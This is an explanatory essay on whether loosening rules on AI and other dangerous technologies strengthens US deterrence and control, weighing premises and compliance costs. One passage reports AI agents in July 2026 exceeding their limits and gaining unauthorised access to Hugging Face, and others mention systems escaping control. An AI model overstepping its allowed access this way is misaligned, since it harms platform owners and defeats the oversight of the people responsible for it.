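# Does Deregulation Help or Hurt a State's Ability to Deter Rivals and Control Dangerous Technologies?

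## What deregulation, deterrence and control mean

Deregulation of a powerful technology means removing, weakening or not enforcing the legal duties of those who build, sell, export or use it. Governments have argued about it for decades over nuclear technology, satellites, encryption and drones, and since 2025 mostly over artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters of looser rules often argue on national security grounds that developers with fewer duties work faster, which gives their country a lead that deters rivals. Critics answer that the same freedom lets dangerous capabilities reach rivals, criminals and terrorists, and leaves a government unable to control even its own developers.

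The United States is the main case today. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the AI safety order of his predecessor, Joe Biden. It is one item in a list of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), with no reason specific to AI. A fuller reason came six months later in the administration's AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", which, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* recounts, made dominance in a global race its primary goal. (The article itself rejects the race idea, both as a description and as a guide to policy.)

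The two camps disagree partly about facts and partly only about words, because "deregulation", "deterrence" and "control" each have several meanings.

### Four kinds of rule

Regulating AI usually means setting rules on building and releasing it: duties to test a product, report on it, get a licence before selling it, or pay for the harm it does (liability). The order that Trump revoked set rules of this kind. According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), it required the developers of certain powerful models to report information to the federal government and carry out red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weak points.

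Export controls are a separate body of law that requires a licence to send goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has used them to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies.

Deregulation can also apply to the inputs AI needs. Models are trained and run in data centres, large buildings full of computers, which require land, electricity and permits. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits and environmental reviews for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand to the grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A hundred megawatts is roughly the average consumption of 80,000 American homes.

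The last group covers which systems the armed forces may adopt, what testing those systems must first undergo, and who has to approve them. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth loosened the approach when he ordered that AI be integrated into a variety of military systems, arguing that "speed wins".

Anyone who claims that deregulation will give a country a lead therefore has to say which rules they mean. A faster permit gets a data centre running earlier but doesn't change what a company must test before it releases a model. A government can also loosen one kind of rule while it tightens another, or do both within one kind. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export-control office did both in one document, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). It introduced new licence requirements for chips, partly to stop Chinese companies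 from renting computing power in third countries, and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of Biden's presidency. The repeal also removed the export classification for AI model weights, as a law firm's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), explains. (Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.) The document therefore tightened controls on chips and loosened them on weights. Eleven months earlier, the same administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes.

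The formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule loosened export controls on paper, but the Commerce Department had already announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and nobody ever enforced it. For most exporters, the announcement probably mattered more than the repeal a year and a half later. The definition of deregulation therefore has to include non-enforcement, as well as the weakening of existing rules. Colorado, for example, passed an AI Act in 2024, and in May 2026 its governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained that the new text drops "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. Enforcement can also tighten regulation without new laws, as it did when the Federal Trade Commission, the US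 consumer-protection agency, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies in 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) contrasts this enforcement pressure with the administration's generally deregulatory approach.

Two measures from 2026 are neither regulation nor deregulation by the definition above, whatever their effects in practice, because they neither add nor remove a legal duty for developers. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, invites developers to give the government early access to their strongest models but does not require a license, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, is a one-page pledge of audits and internal controls that Crowell & Moring's *White House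 Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary.

In a federation, one level of government can tighten rules while another tries to loosen them. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 over a tech trade group's objections, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Until a court or Congress settles that question, the order is better described as attempted deregulation.

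### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

To deter someone is to prevent an act by changing what they expect to get from it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, such as destroying something the attacker values. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, as a fortified border or a well-defended computer network does.

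A stripped-down version of Snyder's reasoning shows where each one acts. Let $V$ be the value that the attacker puts on the prize and $p$ the chance of winning it. Let $C$ be the cost of retaliation and $q$ the chance that retaliation comes. Leaving aside the ordinary costs of fighting, the attack looks worthwhile if

$$pV > qC$$

Suppose $V = 100$, $p = 0.6$, $C = 80$ and $q = 0.5$. The expected gain is 60 and the expected loss is 40, so the attacker goes ahead. Better defences could deter the attack by denial, cutting $p$ to 0.3 and the expected gain to 30. With $p$ still at 0.6, a more convincing threat could deter it by punishment, raising $q$ to 0.8 and the expected loss to 64.

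All four quantities are the attacker's own estimates, which explains the usual three requirements of a threat: the state making it must have the capability to carry it out (otherwise $C$ is small) and the will to do so (otherwise $q$ is small), and the target must know of both. Henry Kissinger, in *The Necessity for Choice* (1961), treated deterrence as the product of these three factors, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. A secret weapon therefore deters nobody, and neither does a well-known one if everyone expects the government that holds it to back down.

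In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling added the condition that a threat must come with an assurance that the punishment will not follow if the target holds back. If the target expects to suffer equally either way, the cost $qC$ applies to both choices and cancels out, so any chance of winning the prize is reason enough to attack. Increasing the means of punishment does not help, and may make the problem worse if the target sees the build-up as preparation for a strike.

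A technological lead might raise $C$, through better weapons, or lower $p$, through better defences. But some rules also deter by denial. Executive Order 14409 treats developers on a voluntary basis, but it also directs federal agencies to secure Defense Department and other national security networks within 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). If the agencies succeed, $p$ falls for anyone who plans to break in. A law requiring power companies to fix known flaws in their software would work the same way, and a government that repealed it for the sake of speed would give up some deterrence by denial in the hope of gaining more deterrence by punishment.

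### Three senses of control

Control is a state's power to decide who gets a technology, to decide what users may do with it, and to keep it within set limits. A state can have any one of these powers without the others.

When a state loses control over who gets a dangerous technology, the result is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or individuals. Nuclear specialists also speak of "vertical" proliferation when an existing arsenal grows, but the word on its own usually means new holders. Control over how lawful owners use the technology is a different matter. Someone who buys a drone legally and flies it into the path of an airliner has not caused proliferation, and no export licence would have stopped them.

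Keeping the system itself within limits depends more on its makers and operators than on its customers. The Soviet state decided who could own a nuclear reactor and who could work in one, but it still lost control of the reactor at Chernobyl in 1986. In a milder case in July 2026, many AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, went beyond their limits and gained unauthorised access to the platform Hugging Face.

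Controlling who gets a technology is hardest when it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or harmful uses. A government can ban private nerve gas with little loss to anyone, but banning capable AI models would also take away their benefits to hospitals and software firms, so it ends up trying to separate acceptable users or uses from dangerous ones. The Congressional Research Service reads Executive Order 14409 as treating the most advanced models much as governments treat sensors and other dual-use equipment.

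AI policy concentrates on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at their time. That definition shifts as models improve, but lawmakers need one that stays fixed long enough to enforce. One option is to set a threshold for training computation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Another option is to test capability directly. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes a classified process under Executive Order 14409 for testing models' cyber capabilities, which the government uses to decide which models count as "covered". A computation threshold is simple to check but becomes outdated. As methods improve, developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a dangerous model can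 fall below the threshold. A capability test avoids that problem, but someone has to run it on every serious candidate, and developers can decline to provide their models if the scheme is voluntary.

A developer can also release a model with open weights, which means publishing the weights so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Researchers and small companies gain a lot from this. But because nobody can recall the copies, the state can no longer decide who holds the model and loses most of its power over what they do with it.

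### How deterrence and control come apart

Imagine a state that doubles its arsenal of some terrible weapon and on the same day publishes the blueprints.

The state's main rival, a country with cities and an army to lose, now faces a larger $C$, so deterrence by punishment against it is stronger, or at least no weaker. But control over who gets the weapon has collapsed, because any group with a workshop and the right materials can start building one. The larger arsenal is useless against many of those groups. They may have no territory to strike, and if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, $q$ is close to zero and doubling $C$ changes almost nothing. The state has therefore helped create enemies it cannot deter. Its gain against the main rival is not secure either, because the rival can also read the blueprints.

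A state can also have control without deterrence. If it built one weapon, locked it in a vault and told no one, it would have nearly perfect control but would deter no rivals, because they wouldn't know the weapon existed.

No government would publish the plans of a bomb. Publishing the blueprint of a dual-use technology seems more reasonable, because the blueprint is also a product that people want to buy or download. Evidence that a policy strengthens deterrence against one rival therefore does not show that it strengthens control, and anyone who defends deregulation on the grounds of deterrence still has to explain how it affects control.

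### US rule changes, January 2025 to early December 2026

The table sorts the main changes by the four kinds of rule. "Looser" and "tighter" refer to legal duties on developers, sellers and users.

| Kind of rule | Date | Change | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and releasing | Jan 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order on AI testing and reporting | Looser | White House |
| | Dec 2025 | Executive order sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Looser in aim | Broadband Breakfast |
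| | May 2026 | Colorado replaces its AI Act with a notice-based law | Looser | Broadband Breakfast |
| | 2026 | Connecticut adopts a broad AI law | Tighter | Broadband Breakfast |
| | June 2026 | Executive Order 14409: voluntary early access to models | No new duty on developers | Congressional Research Service |
| | Sept 2026 | White House Accord with six companies | No new duty | Crowell & Moring |
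| | By Oct 2026 | Illinois requires safety audits; California sets up a process to validate AI auditors | Tighter | Crowell & Moring |
| | By Oct 2026 | Federal Trade Commission investigates AI companies under existing law | Tighter enforcement | Baker Botts |
| Sending abroad | May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will drop the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Morrison Foerster |
| | Dec 2025 | Administration agrees to H200 chip sales to approved Chinese customers | Looser | Lau and colleagues |
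| | Nov 2026 | New licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese firms, and for five countries | Tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| | Nov 2026 | Formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights | Looser on paper | Morrison Foerster |
| Inputs | July 2025 | Faster permits and reviews for large data centres | Looser | White House |
| Military use | Jan 2026 | Hegseth orders faster integration of AI into military systems | Looser in aim | Homeland Security Newswire |

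More export rules may follow soon. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but Congress had not passed the defence bill as of early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but the new members take their seats only in January and Trump keeps his veto. New laws will therefore almost certainly need his support, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

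## The two arguments, premise by premise

In September 2026, a day after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development, a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). That answer skips most of the steps between looser rules and a safer country. Written out, the argument has five premises:

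1. The rules that a government removes were costing developers a significant amount of time.
2. Developers turn the time they save into a lead that lasts.
3. The lead gives their country power that deters rivals.
4. Rivals do not respond in ways that cancel the gain.
5. The remaining gain is greater than the harm from accidents and from the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The argument needs all five premises. A lead doesn't deter a rival if it disappears before it can affect the rival's plans, and stronger deterrence against China doesn't justify a policy that also gives a terrorist group a weapon. Politicians usually defend one or two of the premises and treat the rest as obvious, so anyone who wants to test the argument has to piece it together from several people's statements.

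### The case for deregulation

A rule's drag is the development time lost to it. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations", according to *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) quotes Vance's speech and finds three reasons behind such claims: compliance takes money away from research, official reviews delay releases, and talented people and investors move to countries with fewer rules. All three could happen, but the size of the effect depends on the rule, since regulation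 can mean a report that takes a week to write or a licence that takes a year to obtain.

A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation. This figure partly supports the argument for deregulation, because a rule that causes a three-month delay would use up nearly half of a seven-month lead. But so short a lead also suggests that rivals catch up fast, so the three months a government gains by scrapping the rule may not last either.

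Supporters have several reasons to expect a lead to last. Abiri lists the enormous cost of data centres, the export controls that keep the best chips from China, and the difficulty of replacing a model that customers' software already depends on. A small head start could also grow through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could produce a durable lead, but they think diminishing returns are more likely.

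The belief that superior strength keeps the peace is much older than AI. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski defended it in *World Politics* (second edition, 1968), which Abiri cites as a foundation of the case for speed. Organski disagreed with the many scholars who thought peace depended on a balance of power, with neither side strong enough to be sure of victory. He thought a balance was dangerous because each side might believe it could win. With a clear preponderance, he wrote, "the greatly stronger side need not fight at all to get what it wants", and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. In the notation of the previous section, preponderance lowers the attacker's chance of success $p$ and raises the cost of retaliation $C$.

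But Organski was writing about a *greatly* stronger side, and about national power as a whole. A country half a year ahead in one technology may not be that much stronger overall, so anyone who relies on his theory has to explain how a modest lead in AI becomes a large advantage in intelligence gathering, cyber operations or war. His theory also holds that the danger is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger has nearly caught up, and a challenger six to nine months behind is arguably in that position.

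Sacks has also expressed the common view that rivals will not restrain themselves just because the United States does. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, he wrote that Biden's AI order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not. If China goes as fast as it can whatever Washington does, faster American development will not make it speed up. But a rival can also respond by stealing the technology, sabotaging it, building more weapons of other types, or attacking before the leader's advantage grows. Arbel and Tokson warn of a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global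 AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. A speech is weak evidence of what China would do, but it shows that Beijing publicly objects to the kind of dominance Washington seeks.

According to Arbel and Tokson, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the final premise directly when he said that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system behaves as people intend. Trump seems to think that the risks are small and that the government can already deal with them. He wrote on 14 September 2026 that the government has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", in a post that Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) reproduces. A better reason to discount some of the harm is that much of it would happen anyway if China built the same dangerous system a few months later and let it spread.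 Only the additional damage would then count against American deregulation.

### How the five premises combine

The premises are matters of degree, and a small model shows why that matters. Let $d$ be the months of drag that deregulation removes, $k$ the share of those months that survives as a lead, and $v$ the deterrent value of each month of lead. Let $R$ be the loss from rivals' responses and $H$ the additional harm from accidents and spread. Deregulation makes the country safer if

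$$d \cdot k \cdot v - R > H$$

With the invented values $d = 6$, $k = 0.5$, $v = 10$, $R = 10$ and $H = 15$, the lead is worth 30, rivals' responses reduce that to 20, and the policy is worthwhile because 20 exceeds 15. If rivals copy a little faster, so that $k$ is 0.3, the lead is worth 18, only 8 remains after rivals respond, and the policy makes the country less safe because 8 is below 15. In this second case, rules still cause delays and some of the lead still lasts and deters rivals, but the argument fails because the amounts are too small.

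Deterrence and accidents have no common unit, and the value of a month surely depends on how many months a country already has. The inequality is useful mainly because it multiplies $d$, $k$ and $v$, so if any one of them is close to zero, the argument fails even when the other two are large.

### Narrower versions

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech*. That is close to the full version of the argument for deregulation, though nine days earlier he had acknowledged a need for some regulation, without saying what it would be. Many people who invoke the race with China want less deregulation than that.

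Technology companies often ask for one federal rule in place of many state rules. In March 2025, OpenAI complained to the White House about a "patchwork" of proposed AI laws and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, as Abiri recounts. A company that has to pass one strict federal test may well move faster than one that has to pass fifteen mild and inconsistent tests, so somebody could want a single rulebook for speed and also want more regulation overall. But this version of the argument works only if Congress passes the federal rule. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have blocked state laws without replacing them, so in practice it fit the full version. American Security Project's *U.S. National Security Risks with Artificial Intelligence* raises a related concern, that the December 2025 order against state AI laws will weaken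 oversight.

A different version of the argument combines light rules at home with strict limits on the technology's spread abroad. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, made this case while Biden was president. It called his AI order cumbersome and asked for faster permits for energy and data centres. But it also called for tighter export controls, government evaluations of advanced models, security checks on foreign staff and mandatory cybersecurity standards for the leading laboratories. The essay noted that Google DeepMind had rated its own security below the level that the research institute RAND considers necessary to stop cybercriminals, and that stopping China would require security two levels higher.

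Under the definition in the previous section, a mandatory security standard is regulation, so the essay's programme removes some duties and adds others. This makes it more coherent than the full version in one respect, because it includes a plan for making the lead last. That plan may not work; Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that the United States can preserve a gap in model quality by denying China computing power. The essay also praises America's "vibrant open-source ecosystem" while asking the government to stop the export of model weights. These aims conflict unless the government can tell, before publication, which models are too dangerous to publish.

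### Abiri's three premises

Abiri calls the case for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three premises in it. The "durable lead" assumption is that a burst of speed becomes a lasting advantage. The "low drag" assumption, despite its name, is that drag is high, meaning that rules cause costs or delays "large enough to matter in the race". Abiri rejects this assumption, by which he means that good rules cause little delay or even save time. The "net security benefit" assumption is that the advantages of reaching the frontier first exceed the vulnerabilities that lightly governed development creates.

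That last assumption covers three of the five premises above: that a lead deters, that rivals do not cancel the gain, and that the gain exceeds the harm. These premises are worth separating because they can fail for different reasons. A lead might have no military use, or it might be so useful that a frightened rival attacks.

Abiri rejects all three premises. He argues that leads now close within months, that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, and that racing makes the country less secure at every stage. He takes the stages from 2023 Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and expects disinformation and cyberattacks first, then help with biological weapons within one to three years, and later AI systems that nobody controls.

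Abiri also answers arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed human abilities in strategically important fields. Some supporters of speed say democracies must build AGI first so that authoritarian states do not determine its values. Abiri replies that a country which builds it without safeguards will soon lose it to theft or copying. Others say researchers can make advanced systems safe only by working on them, so rules that delay development also delay safety research. Abiri points out that researchers already have access to frontier models and still cannot fix their failures. He adds that controls need not stop research, since biologists worked with recombinant DNA for decades under the containment rules that followed the 1975 Asilomar conference, without a reported public health incident.

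The remaining argument is that a leader's capability advantages grow while its safety discoveries are free for everyone to use, so a country that slows down would lose its position and gain no safety it could not have had anyway. Abiri's reply to this is less convincing. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which stigmatised offensive programmes while allowing defensive research to continue. But that treaty binds most of the world's states, and the argument is about a country that slows down alone.

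### The counterargument

Critics of deregulation also have an argument with several necessary premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities spread quickly from the developers who first build them.
2. Threats do not deter some of the people who receive them.
3. Defences take longer to build than capabilities take to spread.
4. Rules can slow the spread at a cost that the country can bear.

Arbel and Tokson rely most on the claim that AI knowledge spreads. It leaks through publications, staff who change jobs, theft and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They think racing ahead can therefore speed up a competitor. Even a company that keeps its methods secret shows what is possible when it releases a product, and competitors can then stop spending money on ideas that don't work. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking lasted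 for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) takes the point further with an analogy from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Because Chinese firms distil American models, the United States is like a speedboat pulling a water skier, and if the boat slows down, so does the skier. If this is right, a rule that delays American developers by three months also delays China, and the lead hardly changes. The analogy holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models, since Chinese firms that could advance without them would catch up during the delay.

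The claim about deterrence follows from the model in the previous section, in which threats have little effect on an attacker nobody can identify. The American Security Project cites a cybercriminal who used an Anthropic model to hack and extort 17 organisations, including a defence contractor. An AI system that exceeds its limits because of a training fault is even harder to deter, since no person decided on the act.

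Amodei's case for slowing down rests mainly on the claim that defences lag. He wants to give safety measures time to catch up, which amounts to asking for a longer adaptation period, the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports. In May 2025, Altman had urged the Senate to keep regulation light.

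The claim that rules can slow the spread is probably the hardest to establish, because it conflicts somewhat with the claim that spread is fast. If capabilities leak within weeks whatever a government does, rules cannot slow the spread. The critics' argument works only if the technology spreads quickly without rules and noticeably more slowly with them. It also requires enough countries to adopt the rules, since an American law does not bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights. Abiri himself says that unilateral measures are likely to be inadequate. Gulf News reports that more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures in September 2026, but the United States and China were not among them.

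### What follows if a premise fails

Refuting one premise defeats the case for deregulation, but it doesn't show that regulation helps. If leads in AI lasted only a few weeks, speed would add almost no deterrence, but a badly designed reporting rule would still waste time. To defend the rule, a critic of deregulation has to show that it slows the spread of something dangerous or prevents accidents. Abiri partly accepts this. He says he is not arguing for any particular regulatory approach, but he concludes that his analysis affirms the need for immediate oversight at home and abroad. That conclusion requires evidence that the oversight would work.

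Likewise, if export controls turned out to have no effect on Chinese AI, the critics would lose one of their tools, but this would not show that a faster American industry deters China.

Knowing who benefits from an argument does little to show whether it is correct. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies use the race with China to seek looser rules and government contracts. Townhall also questions the motives of AI executives whose warnings bring them headlines and influence. Both may be right about the motives, but a self-interested person can still be right about how long a lead lasts.

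The two arguments also concern partly different threats, since the case for deregulation is about a rival government and the counterargument is largely about criminals, terrorists and malfunctioning systems. A faster American industry could make China more cautious about going to war but also make cyberattacks by small groups more common. Both sides would then be partly right, and a government would have to decide which danger mattered more. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether this is an arms race at all, because going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly".

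The two arguments contradict each other on how fast capabilities spread and how burdensome rules are. Capabilities spread at different speeds depending on who is trying to get them. China has laboratories and chips and may be able to build its own version of a new model within months. A criminal group can't build one, but it may be able to buy access on the day the model goes on sale.

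## How much safety rules slow development

The case for deregulation assumes that rules slow development significantly, because developers must do compliance work and wait for approval, and because some firms leave. Unclear duties can also cause delays, since managers may hold a project back until the lawyers are satisfied.

Most published estimates of how much safety rules slow development are in money or hours of work instead of months of delay, and they date from before the rules took effect. No developer appears to have published its costs from a year under California's AI law. The estimates can still be used to compare the cost of compliance with the cost of a frontier model.

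### Compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models. It uses the European Parliament's draft of the act, the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumes that a developer would hire five extra people at San Francisco salaries for at least three months to test each model, pay outside evaluators (twice, in case the model failed the first time), and set up documentation and quality management. Compliance would cost about €820,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model, for a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations. For one trained with $10^{26}$ operations, it would cost €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of about €2 billion.

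The Future Society, a think tank, wanted stricter rules. Its percentages are low partly because it counted the full purchase price of the computers as a cost of a single model, although a developer will use them for later models too. It put the investment in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at €457 million, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of $41 million for the training run alone. The cost of compliance is 0.22% of the first figure and somewhat under 3% of the second, which is still a small share.

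How a developer staffs its safety testing affects the pace of development more than what the testing costs. A company that spends a billion dollars on a model can easily afford five more testers, but it can't recover lost months. The Future Society expected internal testing to take three months for a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations and a little over five months at $10^{26}$. If a developer began testing only after training and waited for the results, five months would use up most of the six-to-nine-month American lead that David Sacks claimed. If the testers worked alongside the engineers during training, the delay could be close to zero.

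Some estimates are higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that the EU act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. These figures are for AI systems in general, many of which cost far less than a frontier model, so 17% is not a sound estimate for a model that costs a billion dollars. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives no figure and says only that managing the most serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

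In the United States, the main legal duties specific to frontier developers come from three states, and only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and singles out developers with annual revenue above $500 million (McGuireWoods, *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). Companies can design their own risk practices but must disclose the evidence, an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the new law dropped that bill's annual audits and extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It also replaced fines of up to 30% of a model's computing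 cost with a maximum of $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, then removed it in negotiations, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept one, and from 2028 developers with more than $500 million in revenue will need an independent audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even at ten times what The Future Society allowed for outside evaluation of the largest models, each audit would cost about €4 million.

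Even an opponent of the RAISE Act estimated that compliance would take roughly one full-time employee. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, put the work at 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He got these estimates by giving the bill to several language models and prompting them for numbers, so the figures deserve little confidence, and the draft he used still contained the audits. Rinehart wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. A year later, AEI published a more favourable report, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes this fast.

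The table compares these estimates with a model that costs $1 billion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that training programmes for the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars and projects a cost of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, based partly on a consultancy's figures.

| Rule | Estimated cost | Share of a $1 billion model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU act, Parliament's 2023 draft, largest models | €1.4 million per model | Under 0.2% | The Future Society |
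| EU act, one high-risk system | About $600,000, then $100,000 a year | 0.06% to start | German statistics office, in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 draft | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | Under 0.1%, at an assumed $300 an hour | Rinehart |

The same work is a much greater burden for a smaller company. The Future Society's percentages are about 19 times higher for its smallest models than for its largest, because much of the cost is fixed. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform of 2010, had a similar effect on American banks. Abiri, who otherwise argues that good rules cause little delay, concedes that the act raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year and that some small banks stopped offering mortgages. The revenue thresholds in the state AI laws are meant to spare smaller companies this burden.

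### Waiting for approval

None of the three state laws makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. China's rules do, so China is the best available test of how much requiring approval slows development.

Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed a security assessment and a content review before opening a generative AI service to the public. Abiri, citing the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that the technology company Baidu held back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months until regulators finished their assessment, and that Chinese media blamed the new rules for the delay. Sacks was therefore wrong to suggest that China obviously would not hamstring its own companies. But the case also supports his broader worry, because a delay that long would eliminate a six-month lead.

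Baidu probably spent much of those six months waiting for the government to finish writing its rules, rather than for the review itself. It presented ERNIE Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. Eleven companies had approval by 4 September. Abiri says that once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models cleared review within weeks. Regulators approved more than 40 models in the six months to January 2024, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

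A government can evidently require approval and keep the wait to weeks. It is less clear whether it could check as quickly for the dangers that worry American critics. Much of China's review concerns forbidden content, which is probably quicker to check than whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The wait also delayed the model's release but not the research behind it. Baidu lost sales and user feedback, but its engineers could keep training the next model. Deterrence depends more on what a government can use than on what the public can buy, and a government could use a model that is still waiting for its licence. The broadest AI laws exempt military uses altogether. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* warns that civil rules can still add cost or risk to defence systems because the same companies and products serve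 both markets, but this effect is indirect.

Abiri's main example of fast approval is American drug review. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. According to a 2024 study by Enrique Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues that Abiri cites, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before the reform to about 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of approvals rose.

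The study shows that much of the old delay came from an underfunded office with no timetable, and a government can fix both problems without giving up the review. But 9.9 months is still longer than the lead Sacks claimed, and it leaves out the clinical trials a company must complete before it applies, which usually take years. Licensing frontier models the way drugs are licensed would therefore slow development considerably, even with a well-run agency.

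### Uncertainty and firms that leave

Rules can slow a company down before anyone enforces them. Rinehart objected that under the RAISE draft, a developer whose model passed an independent audit would still have to show that releasing it was not "unreasonably" risky. Nobody can know in advance how a court will interpret that word, so a cautious company might wait. This kind of delay is real but hard to measure, because companies don't announce the releases they postpone for legal reasons.

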